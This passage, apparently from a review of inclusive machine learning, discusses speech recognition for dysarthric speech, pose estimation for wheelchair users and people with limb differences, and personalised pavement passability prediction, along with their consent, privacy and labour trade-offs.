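The Speech Accessibility Project, run from the University of Illinois, records people with speech disabilities and shares the recordings with researchers. The largest previous public English collection suited to standardised tests held 22 hours of speech from 16 people. The project supplied about 415 hours from 524 people for the speech recognition competition mentioned earlier, which *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test data, so a recogniser could not succeed by learning particular voices.

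The best recogniser the organisers tried without further training, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, had a word error rate of 17.8 per cent on the final test. A newer version of Whisper did worse, at 22.8 per cent. The winning team reached its 8.1 per cent by training another public recogniser on the project's recordings. But 10 of the 22 teams did no better than the older Whisper, so access to the data did not guarantee an improvement.

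Further training of any kind might have helped, so the trial needs a comparison with training on typical speech. *Fine-Tuning Automatic Speech Recognition for People with Parkinson's* (2024) made this comparison using an early release of the project's data. Training on impaired speech gave a word error rate 37 per cent lower than training on 100 hours of typical speech, and 26 per cent lower than training on 960 hours. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) found that, for Hungarian, more typical speech hardly helped, while real dysarthric speech greatly reduced errors. These comparisons are good evidence that a lack of impaired speech in the training data caused much of the problem.

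People with Parkinson's disease supplied 73 per cent of the competition's training speech, because the project recruited only them at first. Yet the winning entry helped people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that weakens the muscles, more. The average error rate for their speech fell from 16.3 to 5.1 per cent, while the rate for people with Parkinson's fell from 18.5 to 9.6 per cent. The ALS speakers in the test varied less, which may explain the difference. Among people with Parkinson's, individual error rates still had a standard deviation of 14 points, so the recogniser must have worked badly for some of them. The test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke to report their results separately.

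Engineers have often trained a separate speech recogniser for each person with dysarthria, so that one person's speech patterns would not interfere with another's. Xiao, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *Cross-Learning Fine-Tuning Strategy for Dysarthric Speech Recognition Via CDSD database*, found that training on several Mandarin speakers with dysarthria together reduced errors by up to 13 per cent compared with training on each speaker separately.

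The competition scored entries only on impaired speech, so its results do not show whether the retrained recognisers became worse at typical speech. A transcript that loses the speaker's meaning can also have a lower word error rate than one that keeps it. When someone asked "how do you spell exercise", one system wrote "how do you feel exercise" and another wrote "how to spell exercise". The first had half the error rate of the second.

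### Synthetic wheelchair users

Pose estimation software marks the positions of a person's joints in an image. It often fails on wheelchair users, for example by placing a shin on a wheel. To correct this without photographing anyone, *WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) took recorded and computer-generated human movements, fixed the legs to a wheelchair, and used a game engine to produce 70,000 labelled images. It then trained an existing model on these images and tested it on 2,464 real pictures of wheelchair users from YouTube. The table gives average precision (AP).

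| Further training | Finding the person | Placing the joints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 63.1 |
| Synthetic people without wheelchairs | 31.0 | 53.3 |
| Synthetic wheelchair users | 69.5 | 67.9 |

Adding synthetic images of people without wheelchairs made the results worse (middle row), so the gain came from what the images showed rather than how many there were.

The original model often found the person but drew a box that cut off part of the body, so the doubling in the first column does not mean that the model found twice as many people. When a box had to overlap the annotator's box by only half, AP rose from 71 to 91. When it had to overlap by three-quarters, AP rose from 29 to 83. The gain was largest for people who appeared at medium size, for whom AP rose from 3 to 60. That gain would matter for a car, which needs to detect people at a distance.

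The new training also introduced errors. The model located hips 19 per cent less often, probably because a wheelchair hides them. It drew legs on wheelchair users who had none, and sometimes drew a person in an empty wheelchair. Huang and colleagues tested the model only on pictures of wheelchair users, so it is unknown whether it became less accurate for people on foot.

### New labels for people with limb differences

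The invented legs suggest a fault in the label scheme. The standard 17-point scheme for pose estimation, like Waymo's 14-point template, assumes two arms and two legs. *LDPose* (Ying, Du and colleagues, 2025) added eight points for the ends of residual limbs, which are partial limbs left by amputation or present from birth. *InclusiveVidPose* (Du, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applied this scheme to 313 videos of 398 people. With video, annotators can tell a missing limb from one that is briefly out of sight.

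The most accurate model tested, ViTPose-H, had an AP of 81.5 on the standard joints of people in these videos after training only on COCO, a large general collection of photographs. Training on the videos raised this to 86.7. With new labels added for limb-end points, which it previously could not mark, the model also reached 84.2 on those points.

AP ignores joints that a person does not have, so it does not penalise a model for predicting a leg that isn't there. Du and colleagues therefore also measured how often a model was more confident about a real point than about any anatomically impossible alternative. ViTPose-H did so for only 74 per cent of points, even after training on the videos. Two models that combine information from several frames scored between 0 and 17 on the limb ends. Such models are good at filling in joints that are temporarily hidden, but this leads to errors when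 the joint does not exist.

The next attempt changed the training objective. *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labelled each limb joint as biological, prosthetic or absent. In the earlier LDPose images, only 0.19 per cent of the labelled elbows were prosthetic. An internet search produced 1,807 new pictures, so the researchers used an AI image editor to create more and raised the share to 5.8 per cent.

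In one study, more images alone were often not enough. The study's new training objective gives rare joint types more weight, though less aggressively than worst-group training does. It also penalises impossible combinations, such as a natural wrist beyond an arm that ends above the elbow. The objective improved the classification of rare prosthetic joints by 2 to 6 per cent without making the positions less accurate. The label scheme, the data and the objective had each contributed to the problem, so correcting only one was a partial remedy.

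However, new training data is not always necessary. *Diffusion Models Enable Zero-Shot Pose Estimation for Lower-Limb Prosthetic Users* (2023) tested an older program whose errors on a prosthetic leg were about twice those on the intact leg. A method based on an image-generating model greatly reduced the errors on the prosthetic leg without special training on prosthesis users. It was slightly less accurate on the intact leg, by under two pixels on average.

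### Do remedies for unusual users help everyone?

In 2017 Treviranus wrote that "considering the edge benefits everyone". She reasoned that a system that learns from unusual people copes better with noise and unexpected events. Supporters of similar claims often point to kerb ramps, which cities built for wheelchair users and which also help people with prams and suitcases.

Du and colleagues also measured performance on COCO's ordinary photographs, which mostly show people without limb differences, so their results allow a direct test. The table gives AP on those photographs for five of the 20 model versions.

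| Model | Trained on COCO only | Limb-difference videos added |
|---|---|---|
| ViTPose-H | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| RTMPose-S | 71.6 | 72.2 |
| ViTPose-B | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Swin-L (larger images) | 76.3 | 66.0 |
| YOLOX-Pose-S | 64.1 | 49.1 |

Three of the 20 models improved, none by more than 0.6 points. The other 17 got worse, and the average change was a loss of about 5 points. Du and colleagues attribute the losses to the eight extra keypoints the models had to predict, which left less capacity for the original 17 keypoints. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the largest Swin model lost more than the smallest one. The figures for COCO alone come from a software toolkit's published results, so differences in training may account for part of the loss.

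These results contradict the claim that helping unusual users always helps everyone. They are compatible with the weaker claim that choosing the right model can often help the target group with little or no loss of performance for others. *AJAHR* (Cho et al., 2025) likewise reports that a model trained on synthetic amputees remained "competitive" on other people.

The kerb ramp is a poor analogy for a learned model because a city can add a ramp at one corner without changing the rest of the pavement, while new examples change adjustable values that the model uses for everyone. Ramps can also cause problems for some blind people, who rely on the edge of the kerb to tell where the road begins.

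Treviranus's point about unexpected events remains largely untested, because ordinary photographs contain few of them. A fair comparison would test both versions of a model on scenes that neither was trained on, such as people carrying furniture or crawling after a fall. But the case for these remedies does not depend on the result, because detecting wheelchair users properly is worthwhile even if nobody else benefits.

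### Eight answers from each person

Like worst-group training, adding data for a group can still neglect the group's less typical members. If six in ten cane users can step over a cracked paving slab, a map that marks the slab as passable for cane users is wrong for the other four.

*Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) analysed an existing survey of 135 people who use canes, walkers, scooters, or manual or motorised wheelchairs. Each person looked at 50 street photographs and answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether they could get past the barrier with their own mobility aid. At least 80 per cent of the users of the same aid gave the same answer in only 14 per cent of the combinations of aid and photograph.

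For surface damage, narrow pavements and objects in the way, 30 to 60 per cent of people showed an effect opposite to their group's. For example, manual wheelchair users as a group might answer yes less often when the pavement is narrow, while one member answers yes more often. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since each estimate is based on at most 50 photographs, and a barrier that made no difference to someone would appear to have the opposite effect about half the time. Predicting people's answers to new photographs is a better test of whether the differences are real.

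The researchers' method, PassCal, first describes the scene without using anyone's opinion about whether it is passable. A detector trained on 14,893 street scenes that volunteers had audited estimates the type and severity of the barrier, and an existing vision-language model supplies a more general description. PassCal then scores how passable scene $i$ is for person $p$, who uses aid $a$:

$$\eta_{p,i} = w_a^{\top} x_i + \delta_p^{\top} s_i$$

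Here $x_i$ is the full description of the scene and $s_i$ is the part about barriers. The weights $w_a$ come from other people who use the same aid. The personal weights $\delta_p$ start at zero and change only as far as the person's own answers support, so someone who has given no answers gets the group's prediction. A further adjustment accounts for some people answering "no" or "unsure" more readily than others.

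Maia and colleagues evaluated the predictions with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to the three answers. A perfect prediction scores 0, and giving each answer a one-in-three chance scores 0.67. They tested the predictions on people and photographs they had not used to build the group model.

| Information behind the prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|
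| The photograph and the person's type of aid | 0.550 |
| Other users' actual answers about the same photograph, for the same aid | 0.514 |
| The photograph, the aid and 8 of the person's own answers | 0.479 |
| The photograph, the aid and 20 of the person's own answers | 0.457 |

The second row is the most favourable version of the subgroup average, because it uses what 18 to 42 people with the same aid said about the same photograph. Eight of the person's own answers about other photographs were more informative. Most of that gain came from learning how strict the person was overall, and less from learning which barriers mattered to them. Putting the eight answers in a prompt to the vision-language model did not work (it scored 0.562).

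The people whose answers differed most from everyone else's gained the most. Their Brier score fell by 0.157, compared with 0.039 for the half of participants closest to the crowd. Calibration improved predictions for 68 per cent of participants. Among the 22 scooter users, even 20 answers gave no statistically clear gain. Participants judged photographs of barriers, and nobody checked whether they could get past those barriers in practice.

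### Privacy, labour and simulated disability

Better data about disabled people can increase surveillance, and Moura warns that detailed records of their disabilities can also expose them to discrimination. For example, an insurer or employer could learn from a few answers about pavements that someone's walking is getting worse. Maia and colleagues recommend keeping the personal weights on the user's device, which would reduce this risk.

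Moura also argues that people who share less data should not suffer for it. Personal calibration makes this hard, because someone who declines to answer gets the less accurate group prediction. A developer can at least make the group prediction cautious.

Consent varies among the datasets. The Speech Accessibility Project recruited volunteers with the help of patient organisations, required researchers to sign an agreement and kept the test recordings on a private server. Du and colleagues had permission to use Paralympic archives, but used YouTube clips under copyright exceptions for research. They had approval from an ethics committee, and they share links instead of the clips and remove material after justified complaints. But a copyright exception does not mean that someone who posted a video of their rehabilitation agreed to help train software.

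Asking for consent takes longer and can skew the sample, as the early focus on Parkinson's disease did. Paying participants also attracts fraud. The pavement survey's organisers had to remove 5,239 fraudulent sign-ups. Researchers therefore have a reason to verify participants' disabilities, which means collecting more private information.

Supplying data can take a participant minutes or many hours. The pavement survey took about 25 minutes, and its organisers paid participants. Huber and Kernahan (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, collected 92 hours of read speech from one person with dysarthria. Their recogniser's word error rate was 15.8 per cent after training on 1.4 hours and 10.7 per cent after 22.5 hours. Using all the recordings, plus 8.8 hours of corrections that the person made in a phone app, lowered it only to 9.7 per cent. A short calibration can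 therefore provide much of the benefit.

Even a short calibration becomes a burden if every device requires its own. Ten products that each needed 1.4 hours of speech would take 14 hours, and new versions might need more. A profile that people could move between devices would save this work, but it would also give every company that received it information about their disability.

Synthetic data avoids some of this work but may leave disabled people out of decisions about how software represents them. Huang and colleagues paid 13 wheelchair users 20 dollars an hour to rate how difficult and how common the generated movements were. Removing the lowest-rated tenth of the movements raised AP for joint placement from 64.8 to 65.5, while removing a random tenth raised it to 65.2, so the raters' judgement made only a small difference. All 13 raters had spinal cord injuries and could not represent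 wheelchair users with other conditions.

Generated images can also repeat the gap they are meant to fill. Qi and colleagues discarded about 62 per cent of theirs, often because the editor had drawn an implausible prosthesis or body. One of the six image editors they compared preserved the person's prosthesis or residual limb in only 20 of 100 pictures. These problems support Moura's objection to replacing real data with simulated data. The Hungarian speech trial got its best results by combining real and synthetic recordings. Testing on people who actually use wheelchairs is also essential. It revealed that WheelPose added legs that were not there, an error PMMA could not have revealed because its participants were students in borrowed wheelchairs.

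### Abstaining and offering a human route

A system can flag cases where it cannot predict reliably for someone. PassCal labels a scene "passable", "blocked" or "depends on you". The researchers set its thresholds so that, averaged over people, it would wrongly label at most 5 per cent of all scenes "passable" and at most 5 per cent "blocked". Within these limits, it labelled 27 per cent of scenes either "passable" or "blocked" without any answers from the user, and 42 per cent after eight answers. For the rest, a map could show the photograph and let the user decide.

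This guarantee also holds only on average. People had said they could not get past in 14 per cent of the scenes that PassCal classified as passable. The figure was 11 per cent for cane and walker users and 29 per cent for scooter users. A separate threshold for each mobility aid would restore the limit within each group, but some groups had too few respondents to set one. Maia and colleagues state that PassCal is not a navigation safety system.

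Abstaining is useful only if it leads to a sensible next step, such as a car slowing down or, as the Indian court ordered, a human officer overruling an identity check. A bank could offer a call with a staff member to any customer who asks, without requiring a diagnosis or waiting for software to recognise a disability. It would need enough staff to answer promptly, because a two-week wait would still exclude people.

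Some services can avoid classifying people. The experimental traffic light described earlier gives people more time to cross if its camera recognises their mobility aid. A button that gave extra time to anyone who pressed it would also serve people with invisible disabilities, without deciding who counts as disabled. Some people cannot find or reach a button, so a city might keep the camera as well. People the camera missed could still use the button to get more time.
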